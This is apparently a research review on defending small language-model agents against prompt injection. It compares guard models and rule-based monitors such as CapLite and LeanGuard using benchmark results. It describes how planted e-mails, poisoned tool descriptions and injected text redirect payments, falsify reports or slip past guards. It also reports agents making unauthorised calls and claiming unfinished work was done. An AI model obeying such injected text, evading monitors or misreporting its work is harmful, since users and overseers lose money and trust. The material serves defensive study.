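The remedy didn't work for every model. Qwen2.5 7B did worse on this sorting task than on the simpler question with the risks listed, and GPT-5 mini missed most of the faults.

Chen and colleagues also found that models' scores correlated at about 0.8 with their results on a test of finding false statements about structured data, but at only 0.05 with their resistance to jailbreaks. A tool trace consists largely of nested lists of names and values, and a model that can't follow them can't detect that a weather tool has received a password. Deployers who choose a guard for its record against jailbreaks may therefore be using the wrong measure. Guards did somewhat better on traces of 15 steps or more than on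 those of about five, perhaps because a longer trace contains more of the agent's behaviour relative to the fixed tool definitions.

The benchmark is a better test of whether a guard model can spot faults in a trace than of whether it can stop an attack. A few lines of code can find many of the faults, such as a call to a tool that does not exist. Code or another model inserted the faults into finished traces, so none of them came from an attacker trying to get past the guard.

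### A guard trained on tool calls

Mou and colleagues trained a guard model, TS-Guard, on function calls, as Dolcetti and colleagues had suggested. TS-Guard starts from Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary small model, and checks in order whether the user's request is harmful, whether the proposed call is connected to an injection, and whether the call is safe. Its training reward was 1, minus a third for each wrong answer. Rewarding all three answers produced fewer false positives than rewarding the safety verdict alone.

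They compared it with seven other guards on individual calls from AgentDojo runs, 352 unsafe and 868 safe. They published detection rates and accuracy. The false positive rates below are calculated from those figures and the two counts.

| Guard | Unsafe calls caught | Safe calls wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| TS-Guard | 89% | 7% |
| Qwen3-8B, general model | 92% | 25% |
| Safiron | 56% | 23% |
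| ShieldAgent | 97% | 54% |
| GPT-4o, general model | 100% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general model | 99% | 78% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 22% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 2% | 1% |

GPT-4o caught every harmful call by flagging most calls. Mou and colleagues found that many guards flagged harmless calls simply because the history contained an injection. The two chatbot guards at the bottom instead missed harmful calls, as related models did on TraceSafe. TS-Guard is clearly the best of the eight, and none of its training data came from AgentDojo. Even so, at its 7% false positive rate, the 1,000 calls in the earlier example would produce about 73 false alarms alongside 4 or 5 true ones. The false positive rate may be lower on ordinary traffic, where the history usually contains no injection.

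A detection rate doesn't show how a guard affects the agent's work, so Mou and colleagues also ran whole agents with guards attached. In one setup, based on Meta's LlamaFirewall, an alarm ends the run, and a separate classifier screens the input. In their own setup, TS-Flow, the guard sends its analysis back to the agent, which can then choose another step. The results below are for Qwen2.5-14B, slightly larger than a small model, under indirect injection. ASB is Agent Security Bench, a second set of simulated tasks and attacks.

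| Protection | AgentDojo: ASR | AgentDojo: tasks completed | ASB: ASR | ASB: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 42.6% | 86.5% | 52.3% |
| TS-Guard, alarm ends the run | 1.1% | 36.5% | 6.5% | 50.0% |
| TS-Guard, feedback to the agent | 1.8% | 42.7% | 7.0% | 58.1% |
| ShieldAgent, feedback to the agent | 0.9% | 26.4% | 38.3% | 45.3% |
| Safiron, feedback to the agent | 6.9% | 25.8% | 69.8% | 49.4% |

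Ending the run leaves some tasks unfinished, while feedback recovers them with almost the same protection. The difference was larger when the injection was in the request itself. Ending the run then cut the share of tasks completed from 19% to 4%, because it stopped the legitimate request along with the malicious one, while feedback raised it to 30%.

These are the most encouraging results for guard models so far, but they have limitations. Part of TS-Guard's training data came from ASB, though from different subject areas than the individual calls it was tested on. The attacks were not adapted to the guard. The task figures come from agents under attack, so they don't measure how much the guard disrupts ordinary work. Feedback also leaves part of the decision to the agent. When the guard sent only its safety rating, without the analysis, the ASR on ASB was 26% instead of 7%, and Mou and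 colleagues acknowledge that agents may fail to take in the feedback. For a payment, the application should hold the call regardless of how the agent responds to the feedback.

### Filters that meet unfamiliar attacks

A filter's score on the attacks its developers used to tune it can be very misleading. The filter might stop every attack in 200 development runs and still fail against attacks of another kind. Among the guards that Mou and colleagues compared, Qwen3-8B caught 92% of the unsafe calls from AgentDojo but 27% of those from ASB, and GPT-4o fell from 100% to 60%. One likely reason is that some of ASB's tools are themselves harmful, which most guards failed to infer from the tools' descriptions. TS-Guard, which had been trained on other parts of ASB, caught 94% of the unsafe calls from ASB.

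A guard can also increase wrongful refusals without measurably improving security. Shaw, whose rebuilt benchmark the previous section described, tested a language-model judge as a defence. Wrongful refusals rose to 11.5%, though the judge didn't cause all of them, because undefended agents also have a rate above zero on Shaw's measure. Security did not improve, but the undefended agents had followed at most one of the 43 attacks, which left almost no room for improvement. The result therefore doesn't show that the judge would fail against stronger attacks.

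### Whether a small guard shares the agent's weaknesses

A guard model's usefulness depends most on whether it fails on the same attacks as the agent. If a 7-billion-parameter agent can't tell the user's instructions from a fraudster's, a guard of the same size may not be able to either. Suppose an agent obeys 20% of injections and a guard misses 10% of malicious calls. If their errors are independent, 2% of attacks get through. If the guard misses half of the attacks that fool the agent, 10% get through.

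The results from Dolcetti and colleagues suggest that attackers can influence a guard. In all three of their attacks, the malicious call was the same function with the same argument. When Qwen3 8B made that call, the guard that compared calls with queries caught it 95% of the time after a direct injection, 100% after an attack that poisoned both descriptions and code, and 19% after one that poisoned only descriptions. Only the attacker's text differed, so the guard's verdict must have depended on that text.

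A small model can learn a guard's job better because the job is narrower. The agent must understand any request, plan the steps and write correct calls, whereas the guard only has to classify one call. TS-Guard is good evidence for this because the same test includes the model it was trained from, Qwen2.5-7B. Before the training, that model wrongly flagged 78% of the safe AgentDojo calls and caught 99% of the unsafe ones. Afterwards, it wrongly flagged 7% and caught 89%. When Aljumaily and colleagues used the same base model as an agent, it proposed the attacker's call in 86% of trials. Size seems to matter little for guards too, since Qwen3 4B did about as well on TraceSafe as the version eight times larger.

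Specialisation alone is not enough. ShieldAgent also started from Qwen2.5-7B and learned to judge agents, but it wrongly flagged 54% of the safe calls. The chatbot guards had safety training on the wrong material and let nearly every injection through. A deployer therefore has to test a guard on the agent's own tools and traffic, including many legitimate calls, before relying on it. Adding a 7-billion-parameter guard to a 4-billion-parameter agent also more than doubles the memory needed on the office's machine, which cancels part of the saving that made the small agent attractive.

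A guard has a narrower job than the agent but shares its weakness, because both read text that an attacker can write. In the LLMail-Inject contest described earlier, some teams got past both a text classifier and a language-model judge, although the judge took them several times as many attempts. None of the tests of TS-Guard, Granite Guardian or the TraceSafe guards let attackers learn from repeated attempts. A deployer can reduce the guard's exposure by giving it only the user's request and the proposed call, but the guard then can't check where an account number came from. Code can compare the payee with a list of approved accounts without reading the e-mail.

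## Tests of deterministic monitors that decide before a call is executed

A program that checks payees against a list of approved accounts doesn't follow instructions in an e-mail, but how well it protects the user depends on the list. The same list won't work for every request, because a payment to the printing firm is right when the worker asks for it and wrong when the worker asks only for a summary. Some designs have the agent's own model write the rules, some use a fixed procedure that works from the user's request, and others have people write them in advance. On the evidence so far, the choice of who or what writes the rules matters more than how strictly the code enforces them.

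### Rules that the agent's model writes

In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model turns the user's request into a privilege policy, a list of rules about tool names and arguments. For the invoice summary, the policy might allow `read_email` for messages from the printing firm and nothing else. Code blocks any proposed call that matches no rule. As the agent learns more, the model proposes changes to the policy, and a solver (a program that settles logical questions exactly) checks whether each change would permit anything new. Changes that only remove permissions take effect at once. The rest, about 6% of changes on AgentDojo, need approval from a person or a preset rule. Progent cut the ASR on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% in its developers' own tests.

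*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's updates still depend on the model's ability to filter malicious instructions out of tool results, so an injection could lead the model to relax the rules. The criticism applies to a version that protected updates with two separate prompts. The approval step addresses the problem better, but only if the approver is strict, and Progent also has a setting that approves every expansion automatically.

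*IPIGuard* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes the agent plan before it reads any outside data. The model draws a graph of the tool calls the task needs and how they depend on each other's results. While carrying out the plan, the agent can fill in arguments it couldn't know beforehand and add calls that only read data, but it can't add a call that changes anything. An attacker can still try to alter a call already in the plan, such as a payment the user requested. To counter this, IPIGuard invites the agent to act on any instruction it finds and returns a fake success message. This is meant to make the agent treat the attacker's instruction as done and fill in the real payment as the user wanted.

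*DRIFT* (2025) also starts with a plan. A model writes the expected sequence of calls and a checklist of their parameters. When the agent departs from the sequence, another model judges whether the departure is acceptable. A further component removes from the agent's memory any instructions that conflict with the user's request. DRIFT is only partly deterministic, because a language model can still approve an unplanned call.

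In CaMeL, as Xu and colleagues describe it, the model writes a whole program from the request, and a separate model reads the untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where every value came from. If the program tries to call `send_payment` with an account number from a stranger's e-mail, a rule can block the call because of the number's origin. CaMeL's developers, not the model, wrote these rules for each of AgentDojo's four settings.

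### What small models wrote

All four systems were designed and tested mainly with large hosted models. Xu and colleagues ran them on the 15 open models from their AgentDojo experiment, using a single model for every role within each defence. The table includes their own system, CapLite, which doesn't let the model write any rules.

| Defence | Successful attacks (of 13,935) | Models with at least one | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Tokens per task |
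|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,322 | 15 | 59.4% | 50.2% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 676 | 14 | 43.8% | 40.6% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 435 | 13 | 40.1% | 35.7% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 214 | 11 | 35.7% | 34.9% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 20 | 3 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0 | 0 | 28.1% | 29.0% | 17,100 |

All of these systems help. But with Progent there were still 29% as many successful attacks as with no defense, compared with less than 3% in the developers' own test.

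Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT use the model's output to decide what is allowed, so an overly permissive rule lets an attack through. CaMeL instead runs a program the model writes, and a bad program usually does nothing. On eight of the 15 models, CaMeL had no runnable program in more than 15% of episodes, even after up to ten rounds of repair. The figure was 68% on Granite-4.2-8B, because the model returned no code. In one Slack task without an attack, CaMeL called Qwen3-1.7B 30 times and never executed a tool. CaMeL was comparatively secure, and 17 of its 20 security failures came from one model, LFM2.5-2.6B.

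Progent's policies could also be too strict. Depending on the model, they blocked between 25% and 77% of the write calls that agents attempted under attack. Some of those calls were the attacker's, but even when there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell by 16 percentage points.

Attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded more often with two of the defences than with none. They succeeded 33 times in 929 episodes against the undefended model, 38 times under Progent and 71 times under IPIGuard. The increase of five under Progent could easily be chance, but the doubling under IPIGuard is less likely to be. The doubling may be because IPIGuard's plan leads a weak agent through steps it would otherwise have abandoned, so it reaches the planted text more often. Consistent with this, the agent used about five times as many tokens per task under IPIGuard as without it.

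Bigger models did not write more reliable rules. Under Progent, the ASR rose from 3.0% to 14.2% across the Qwen3 family and from 0% to 12.7% across Gemma 4, but much of that rise occurred because larger agents are easier to hijack. Comparing successful attacks with and without Progent separates this effect from the reliability of the rules. The share of successful attacks that remained under Progent was 44%, 32%, 22% and 47%, from the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest, which shows no trend.

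IPIGuard's exception for read calls left it vulnerable to the attack that asks the agent to fetch a web address. This attack succeeded 69 times in 168 under IPIGuard, compared with 85 times with no defence and 21 times under Progent. These results count against An and colleagues' argument that the agent can safely add read calls because they carry out no concrete action.

Xu and colleagues also tested a cruder defense on eight of the models: AgentDojo's built-in tool filter, which limits the agent to the tools that the task seems to need. Attackers succeeded 226 times against the filter, compared with 466 times against Progent and 348 against IPIGuard on the same models. Under attack, agents completed 31% of tasks with the filter, 33% with Progent and 35% with IPIGuard. A short list of tools probably leaves a small model fewer ways to go wrong than a policy or a graph does.

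There are reasons not to dismiss these systems. Xu and colleagues tested competitors of their own system on one benchmark. They describe updating Progent's policy after every successful call but mention no approval step, and a strict approver would have stopped some of the attacks.

A deployer could also have a larger model write the rules, since An and colleagues note that one model can plan and another execute. Planning needs only the user's request, which is trusted, so this might take only one hosted call per task, although the request would then leave the office's machine. Sankar and colleagues had a 27-billion-parameter model write Progent's policies for τ²-bench, the customer-service test. Agents made a forbidden change in 2.6% of episodes with Progent and 2.0% without it, which is not a significant difference. But most of those changes were calls that the task needed, made too early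 or in the wrong circumstances. Progent is designed to block calls that the task doesn't need, so the result is weak evidence about how well it would stop attacks.

### Taking the rules from the request

CapLite derives its rules in code, without using a model. Before any request arrives, it sorts the tools by the verbs in their names and descriptions. For example, `read_email` counts as a read call and `send_payment` as a write call. CapLite blocks any tool whose verb it doesn't recognise. It then separates each write tool's *authority fields*, the arguments that decide whom or what the call affects, such as the recipient and the amount, from message text, dates and on/off settings.

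Suppose the worker writes: "Pay 480 euros to account 7731 on the due date of the printing firm's latest invoice." The fraudster's e-mail asks for payment into a different account. CapLite handles the request like this:

1. The *Planner* is the agent's model in its first role. It sees the request and the tool definitions but no e-mail. It commits to one write call, `send_payment`, with account 7731, the amount 480 and a placeholder for the date. No later step can add another write call.
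2. The *Reader*, the same model again, makes up to ten read-only calls and opens the e-mail. It may believe the fraudster's instruction, but it has no way to make a payment.
3. Code collects the dates that appear in the e-mail, and the *Binder* has the model choose one of them. The model can't supply a value of its own. If the Planner had left the account open as well, the Binder's list would have contained only accounts that the worker had named.
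4. The *Mediator*, which is ordinary code, checks the finished call against the tool's schema and compares its authority fields with the request. Both 7731 and 480 appear there, so it lets the payment through.

The match must be exact, so a request that mentions 100 euros does not authorise a payment of 1 euro. If the worker had asked only for a summary, the Planner should have committed to no write call. Even if it had wrongly planned a payment, the Mediator would have refused it because the request contained no account number. When the account number is only in the e-mail, CapLite asks the worker to confirm it.

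Two guarantees follow from this design:

- The agent executes only write calls that the Planner committed to before reading any data, and in the same order. It may stop early.
- Every authority field in an executed write call holds a value that the user stated or confirmed.

Both apply even if an attack persuades the model, so more persuasive wording doesn't help the attacker. But neither ensures that each value goes in the right place, so if the worker names two suppliers and two amounts, the model could still pair them wrongly.

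No attack succeeded against CapLite in the 13,935 episodes of the main test. None succeeded in 7,432 episodes where the attacker also named the right tools, in 168 where the attacker wanted a web request, or in 104 where the attacker planted a record matching the user's description of the real one. The planted-record attack succeeded 49 times against the undefended agents. The zeros follow from CapLite's design, so these tests mainly confirm that the code works as intended and that the attackers' goals all required something the user hadn't asked for. Xu and colleagues left out one AgentDojo goal that needs no tool call, because CapLite doesn't defend against it.

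Xu and colleagues chose the lists of verbs and field names in CapLite's policy by hand. To check the lists, they compared the results with labels from a language model. The two agreed on all 74 tools but only 57 of the 79 arguments of write tools. CapLite was too strict on 5 arguments. According to the labels, the other 17, mostly dates and times, should be checked against the request, but the Mediator doesn't do this. The fraudster in the example above could therefore change the payment date but not the payee.

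To find out which parts matter, Xu and colleagues removed one at a time on eight models:

| Version | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks (of 7,432) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 47.2% | 1,258 |
| CapLite | 25.6% | 0 |
| Without the Mediator | 31.2% | 106 |
| Planner can add write calls after reading | 27.7% | 53 |
| Binder can write its own values | 23.6% | 0 |
| Without the component that writes the final answer | 12.5% | 0 |

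Planning the write calls in advance, without the Mediator, reduces successful attacks by 92%, and using the Mediator without a fixed plan reduces them by 96%. Each defense stops some attacks that the other misses. An attacker can still change the payee in a planned payment if there is no Mediator, or add a call that uses only values from the request if there is no fixed plan.

### Rules that people write in advance

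A company with a written policy doesn't need to invent new rules for every request. For LeanGuard, Sankar and colleagues took the policies of τ²-bench's simulated retailer, airline and telecoms company, had a language model draft rules from them, and corrected the draft by hand. They ended up with 45 rules for 43 tools, written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The monitor decides each call as follows:

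allow = (at least one permit holds) and (every requirement holds) and (no prohibition applies) and (no check ends in an error)

For the invoice agent, a permit might allow payments in general. The requirements might be that the payee is a known supplier and that the worker has confirmed this exact payment, and a prohibition might block transfers abroad. The last condition covers missing information, because without it a rule such as "the payee is not on the fraud list" could evaluate to true whenever the list failed to load.

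Rules can also refer to earlier events. For example, an agent may have to look up an order before changing it, and may be allowed to change it only once. LeanGuard records a call just before the tool runs, so an agent still waiting for a bank to respond to a payment can't pay a second time. A user's confirmation applies to one specific call and can be used only once. A sentence in an e-mail claiming that the user has agreed never counts as confirmation.

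The proofs establish that the monitor applies its rules exactly as the rule language defines them, but they can't show that the rules are right. If the people who translated the company's policy into rules left something out, the monitor will enforce the incomplete version.

On DTap, the platform of simulated applications, LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9% and that of indirect attacks from 22.3% to 3.8%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. Attacks and ordinary tasks both failed more often largely because Sankar and colleagues ran LeanGuard in a read-only deployment, where the agent could read the customer's records and public data but was not permitted to make any write calls. This blocked legitimate trades as well as fraudulent ones. In finance and legal work, the monitor reduced both successful attacks and completed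 tasks to zero.

Telecoms is the exception, because its ordinary tasks rarely need write calls. Agents there completed 75% of tasks with or without LeanGuard, which cut the success rate of direct attacks from 55.1% to 2.4%. Sankar and colleagues take this as evidence that protection need not reduce utility. That is true for read-only work, but a deployer could get much the same result by removing the write tools. The DTap results don't show whether LeanGuard's rules can distinguish a legitimate payment from a fraudulent one.

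On τ²-bench, where the rules did allow write calls under the right conditions, LeanGuard barely affected task completion. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without it and 70.9% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. But τ²-bench doesn't include attacks. LeanGuard's strong protection was measured in a different setup, so these results don't show that a deployer can get that protection while keeping task completion nearly unchanged.

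### How good the rules have to be

Aljumaily and colleagues measured both the protection and the drawbacks of four monitors, using agents that had write access and 13 tasks the team designed. The least strict monitor allows only certain tools. The second also checks the arguments of each call, and the third checks them more carefully. The strictest grants only the permissions the current task needs and stops confidential data from leaving once the agent has read it.

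They tested each monitor in two ways. First, they ran 33 harmful calls through it directly, including the same harmful call written in different ways. Then they put it in front of two real models facing 156 attacks each:

| Monitor | Harmful calls admitted (of 33) | Attacks that succeeded, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Attacks that succeeded, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not tested | 66% | 86% |
| List of allowed tools | 27 | 42% | 67% |
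| Simple argument checks | 18 | 10% | 21% |
| Careful argument checks | 6 | 9% | 22% |
| Permissions for the task | 1 | 1.3% | 7.7% |

With the strictest monitor in place, the smaller model still proposed the attacker's call in 64% of episodes and the larger one in 84%, about as often as without the monitor. The monitor blocked nearly all of these calls. Every attack that got through was in one task, where the agent had permission to write a report and wrote a false one.

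The two middle monitors looked equally good when tested with real models, because the attackers always wrote a harmful call in the same form. In the direct test, the simpler one let through three times as many harmful calls as the other. A deployer who tested both against a fixed set of attacks would have no reason to choose the better one.

The strictest monitor's low rates also need some caution, because Aljumaily and colleagues used the same permissions to run the monitor and to decide whether an attack had succeeded. They acknowledge that the rates therefore follow partly from the experiment's design. The experiment is best read as a measure of what a monitor achieves when its rules are right. The researchers used a simulation to estimate the effect of missing rules. With an agent that obeys every attack, average harm on a scale from 0 to 10 was 0.7 with all the rules in place, 1.6 with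 80% of them and 5.3 with 40%. The scale and the attacker are assumptions, but it seems right that forgetting one rule in five would matter a great deal. The 13 tasks were also known in advance, whereas Progent and CapLite try to solve the problem of writing equally exact permissions for whatever an office worker may type next.

### Where the lost tasks go

Depending on the study, a monitor costs most of the agent's usefulness or nothing at all:

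| Monitor and test | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|
| LeanGuard, DTap, read-only | 53.1% | 12.5% |
| CapLite, AgentDojo, under attack | 50.2% | 29.0% |
| LeanGuard, τ²-bench | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| Permissions for the task, Qwen2.5-7B | 99% | 99% |
| Permissions for the task, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 50% | 71% |

The most obvious cause of lost tasks is a set of rules that doesn't permit the write calls the task requires. Sankar and colleagues examined the 1,918 ordinary DTap tasks that agents completed without LeanGuard and failed with it. In 992 of them, the monitor refused to register the patient at the start of a medical case, so none of the later steps could work. In another 810, it first refused some other write call for which the deployment had issued no authority or approval. Only 103 tasks first ran into a check that LeanGuard couldn't complete. These losses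 come from how Sankar and colleagues set up the deployment. Issuing the right permissions would avoid many of them, but would also give attackers more permitted calls to exploit.

CapLite's losses have a different cause, since its rules do allow writes. In the experiment that removed one part at a time, CapLite cost 21.6 points of ordinary task completion, and removing the Mediator recovered only 5.6 of them. Most of the loss therefore comes from the way CapLite makes the agent work, and in particular from having to settle every write call before reading anything. Xu and colleagues traced the failures across all 15 models:

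- In 43%, the Planner had committed to the wrong write calls or left some out.
- In 38%, nothing stopped the agent, but it still got the task wrong.
- In about 11%, a tool returned an error.
- In 8%, CapLite asked for a confirmation that nobody in the test was there to give.

Even if a user had answered those questions and every one of those tasks had then succeeded, CapLite would have completed only about 34% of ordinary tasks instead of 28%.

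A fixed plan also can't handle a request such as "pay every unpaid invoice in this folder", because the number of payments depends on what the agent finds. CaMeL's programs can handle it by repeating a step for each item. Gemma-4-12B writes working CaMeL programs about 97% of the time. Under attack, it completed 55.5% of tasks with CaMeL and 42.0% with CapLite, and no attack succeeded with either system. A deployer who has already chosen that model should probably prefer CaMeL, even though it uses more than twice as many tokens.

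CapLite reduces task completion most for the most capable small models. Under attack, Qwen3-1.7B completed 14.2% of tasks without it and 13.4% with it, while Qwen3.5-9B fell from 84.4% to 33.2%. With DRIFT, Qwen3.5-9B completed 73.6% of tasks, and attackers succeeded in 12 of 929 episodes. I would accept that risk for an agent that manages a calendar. For one with access to a bank account, I would put only the payments behind something like CapLite and let the agent do its other work more freely.

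The content of the refusal message may also matter. On τ²-bench, agents completed 68.9% of tasks when LeanGuard's message stated only that the call hadn't been executed, and 70.9% when it also named the broken rule and gave a hint. That difference could be due to chance, but the explanation did change how the agents behaved. Blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, and the share of refused actions that agents later carried out properly rose from 5.5% to 9.1%.

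LeanGuard can sometimes find a correction for a call it refuses. Sankar and colleagues replayed 252 refusals caused by a wrong argument value, and a search in Lean found a permitted version of the call for 88 of them, usually within 2 milliseconds. Most of the corrections redirected a refund to the original payment method. The researchers ran this search only after the episodes had ended, so no agent has yet used the corrections.

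Combining a monitor with other defences can reduce a weak model's task completion more than the monitor alone does. Aljumaily and colleagues combined their strictest monitor with markers around untrusted text and a detector run by the agent's own model. No attack succeeded against either the 7-billion-parameter model or the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The larger model still completed every ordinary task, but the smaller one completed 44%, compared with 71% with the monitor alone.

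### Mistakes without an attacker

The bottom row of the table above shows that the 1.5-billion-parameter model's task completion was 21 points higher with the strictest monitor than with no defence. Without a monitor, this model often made unauthorised calls even when nobody was attacking. The strictest monitor stopped all of them, which Aljumaily and colleagues say explains the rise. The 95% interval is wide, from 5 to 35 points, but all four monitors raised completion for this model. None made much difference to the 7-billion-parameter model, which made no unauthorised calls when nobody was attacking.

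LeanGuard's records from τ²-bench show what kinds of mistake small agents make when they serve customers under a company policy. Sankar and colleagues sorted the calls that it stopped into five categories, and a call can belong to more than one:

| Mistake | Example | Calls stopped |
|---|---|---|
| No authority | Changing an order without the customer's confirmation | 572 |
| Invalid call | Calling a tool that belongs to the customer's own phone | 551 |
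| Wrong order | Cancelling a flight before looking up its details | 411 |
| Forbidden by policy | Cancelling a non-refundable ticket | 313 |
| Wrong circumstances | Cancelling a flight that has already left | 157 |

LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls, but that total greatly overstates the damage it prevented. Agents often repeated a call after a refusal, 164 of the calls broke only rules that were stricter than the company's own policy, and many of the invalid calls would have failed anyway. Sankar and colleagues got a more realistic estimate by replaying the unguarded runs. They found at least 33 forbidden calls that had gone through and changed something, in 28 of 1,390 episodes (2%). The true number is probably higher, because the replay couldn't check whether customers had given their confirmation.

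TS-Guard, the guard model that Mou and colleagues trained on tool calls, reduced the number of episodes with such a change only from 28 to 22, which could be chance. Its training covered harmful requests and injections, and cancelling a ticket is neither. Only the airline's policy forbids the cancellation, which is a good reason to put such rules in code.

In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary failures on a larger scale but tested only large models. They gave six models 580 tasks in areas such as e-mail, calendars and finance. In about two thirds of the tasks, every tool worked normally. In the rest, the tools returned errors, incomplete data, too much data, ambiguous matches or planted instructions. The best combination of model and software got 74.8% of the tasks right.

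The stronger models mostly failed by leaving out a call the task needed, which accounted for 57% of GPT-5.2 Pro's failures. Calls in the wrong order made up less than 5% of failures for every model. On τ²-bench, by contrast, LeanGuard stopped several hundred such calls, perhaps because companies require agents to identify the customer first.

Naik and colleagues tested three checks that run before each call and look for bad arguments, skipped steps and needless calls. With the checks, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 30 of the 151 tasks it had previously failed and failed 2 of the 429 it had previously got right, a net gain of about 5 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 makes all three judgements, although the researchers call the checks rule-based, so the result is evidence for guard models and not for deterministic monitors. Sonnet 4.5 also wrote the tasks and graded the answers, and most of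 the researchers work for Vectara, which sells an agent platform.

A deterministic monitor can only partly address the most common failure in that study. It can block a calendar booking if the agent hasn't yet checked for conflicts. But if the agent stops halfway and tells the user that the job is done, the monitor has no proposed call to check.

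## Risks that remain after filtering

Even if a monitor blocks every payment to an account the worker never named, the office's agent can still email a false statement to the right supplier or tell the worker that a bill is higher than it is. Checks miss such harm for several reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

### Permitted calls with false content

A rule about who may receive an e-mail is much easier to write than one about what the e-mail may contain. CapLite checks the recipient, but the agent's own model writes the message body after reading data that an attacker may have planted, and Xu and colleagues put no constraint on that text. A fraudster may therefore still influence what the office tells its suppliers, even if they can't redirect its payments.

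The strictest monitor that Aljumaily and colleagues tested has the same gap. In trials with real models, the only attacks that got past it were false reports in one task, where the attacker wanted a report on pressure readings to call the pressure normal. Qwen2.5-7B wrote the false report in all 12 of that task's trials, assuming the 156 trials were split equally among the 13 tasks. The 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote it twice. The scorer counted only reports that contained the attacker's exact phrase, so either model may have written other false reports in different words.

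Aljumaily and colleagues also simulated a worse case, in which a fully compromised model always obeys the attacker and tries every attack in their collection. The simulation did not use a real language model. Without a defence, every episode reached the maximum harm score of 10. With the strictest monitor, the attacker still succeeded in 23.1% of episodes, but the mean harm score was 0.69 and no severe action went through.

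Those two figures match success on three of the 13 tasks at 3 points each. The scale gives 3 points for writing any file, whatever it contains, but a report that wrongly lists a pipeline's pressure as normal could be far more dangerous than that score implies. If each of the three files scored 9 points, the same as changing a control setting, mean harm would be 2.1. The 23.1% also doesn't predict the rate in other deployments, because it depends on how many of the 13 tasks let the agent write free text that someone will act on. A deployer would have to count such tasks in its own work.

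Stricter checks on arguments would not help here, because the agent is allowed to write the report. Code can sometimes compare a statement with a trusted record, such as a pressure reading in a sensor database, but someone has to write that comparison for each kind of statement.

### Harm without a write call

Some attacks don't need a tool call that changes anything, because the agent does the harm in its answer. When Sankar and colleagues ran LeanGuard on DTap, 289 of 6,051 scored attacks (4.8%) still succeeded. LeanGuard allowed no calls in 158 of these and only read calls in the other 131.

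| Setting | Attacks that still succeeded | What the attacker obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 132 | Manipulated diagnoses, ignored allergies, needlessly expensive drugs, inflated bills |
| Customer service | 74 | False statements of company policy (40), abusive messages (32), disclosed personal data (2) |
| Travel | 58 | Requests for personal details (32) or payment details (26) that the agent did not need |
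| Telecoms | 25 | Financial fraud, such as a misreported bill (21), leaked credentials or phone numbers (4) |
| Finance, legal work, file systems | 0 | Nothing |

A monitor that checks only tool calls will miss the error when an agent looks up a bill and then misstates the total, because the lookup is legitimate and the false figure appears only in the answer.

There were no write calls partly because the set-up was read-only. More attacks would probably have succeeded if write calls had been allowed. The medical figures are a poor guide to normal use, because LeanGuard refused to register the patient in most of those cases. Outside medicine, 157 of 4,375 attacks succeeded (3.6%). But the customer-service and travel attacks that the benchmark scores on the answer alone succeeded 30.2% of the time with LeanGuard, compared with 41.0% without it.

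AgentDojo has a similar attack, in which a planted review asks the agent to include a certain sentence in its answer. In one such episode with Gemma-4-12B, Xu and colleagues found that the agent repeated the sentence with no defence and under Progent, IPIGuard and CapLite. It did not repeat the sentence under CaMeL, because the model in charge of the task never read the review. That separation suits an agent that only has to book a hotel, but an agent that has to summarise the reviews must pass on their content in some form.

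A second model could check answers before the user sees them. It might well flag a request for card details, but it can't detect a misstated bill unless it also has the correct total.

### Rules, tools and routes that the check relies on

LeanGuard's protection depends on correct rules and on accurate facts from the application. In an audit by Sankar and colleagues on τ²-bench, a judge model flagged 97 of more than 10,000 calls that LeanGuard had admitted, which gives a rough idea of how often the rules or facts were wrong. LeanGuard had no rule for 34 of the flagged calls. Some of these transferred a customer to a human too early, but 14 concerned only the order in which the agent handled a customer's requests, which the company policies don't regulate.

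In other cases, the monitor applied the right rule to false evidence. A separate model stood in for the customer's confirmation screen and sometimes recorded approvals incorrectly, for instance by leaving out the customer's payment limit. Many of the judge's objections were mistaken because the judge couldn't see facts such as a recorded trip abroad.

**Poisoned tool descriptions.** A deployer who connects an agent to an outside tool server also has to trust the server's tool descriptions. In *Think Twice Before You Act*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned the descriptions of low-risk tools to make the agent misuse a different, legitimate tool, such as one that sends money. The agent never has to call the poisoned tool, so blocking calls to it doesn't stop the attack.

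In one study, researchers poisoned about 40% of the tools in each AgentDojo setting and tested five existing defences, including Progent and DRIFT, with GPT-4o. The defences helped, but the attack success rate stayed fairly high. The researchers also added text to the tool descriptions to mislead the model that writes the rules for Progent and DRIFT, so the poison can affect the rules before the monitor checks any calls. Without a defence, GPT-4o-mini carried out 10.3% of the attacks. This rose to 19.6% when the researchers poisoned four heavily used tools and added a lookalike of the tool they wanted to misuse.

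The team's own defence, Tool-Guard, uses a language model to check each proposed call without showing it the tool descriptions. If a call doesn't fit the task, or contains a value of unknown origin, the agent plans again with that tool separated from the other tools' descriptions. Tool-Guard kept the average attack success rate over five runs below 2% on each of three models. An attacker who repeatedly rewrote the descriptions to get past it reached 2.1% on GPT-4o-mini. All three models were hosted, so a small local model may not check calls as well.

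CapLite bases its policy partly on the wording of tool descriptions, so a malicious server could influence the policy directly. Xu and colleagues assume the tools are trustworthy, and a deployer can make that assumption safer by reviewing each description once and loading only the reviewed copy.

A monitor can't stop a call that reaches the bank without going through the monitor. Sankar and colleagues assume that every call goes through it, and they didn't measure how often real applications let calls bypass it. General shell access is an obvious danger because one permitted command can run a script that does many things. LeanGuard blocked 5,792 calls on DTap because it couldn't determine what they would do, and almost half were general shell commands.

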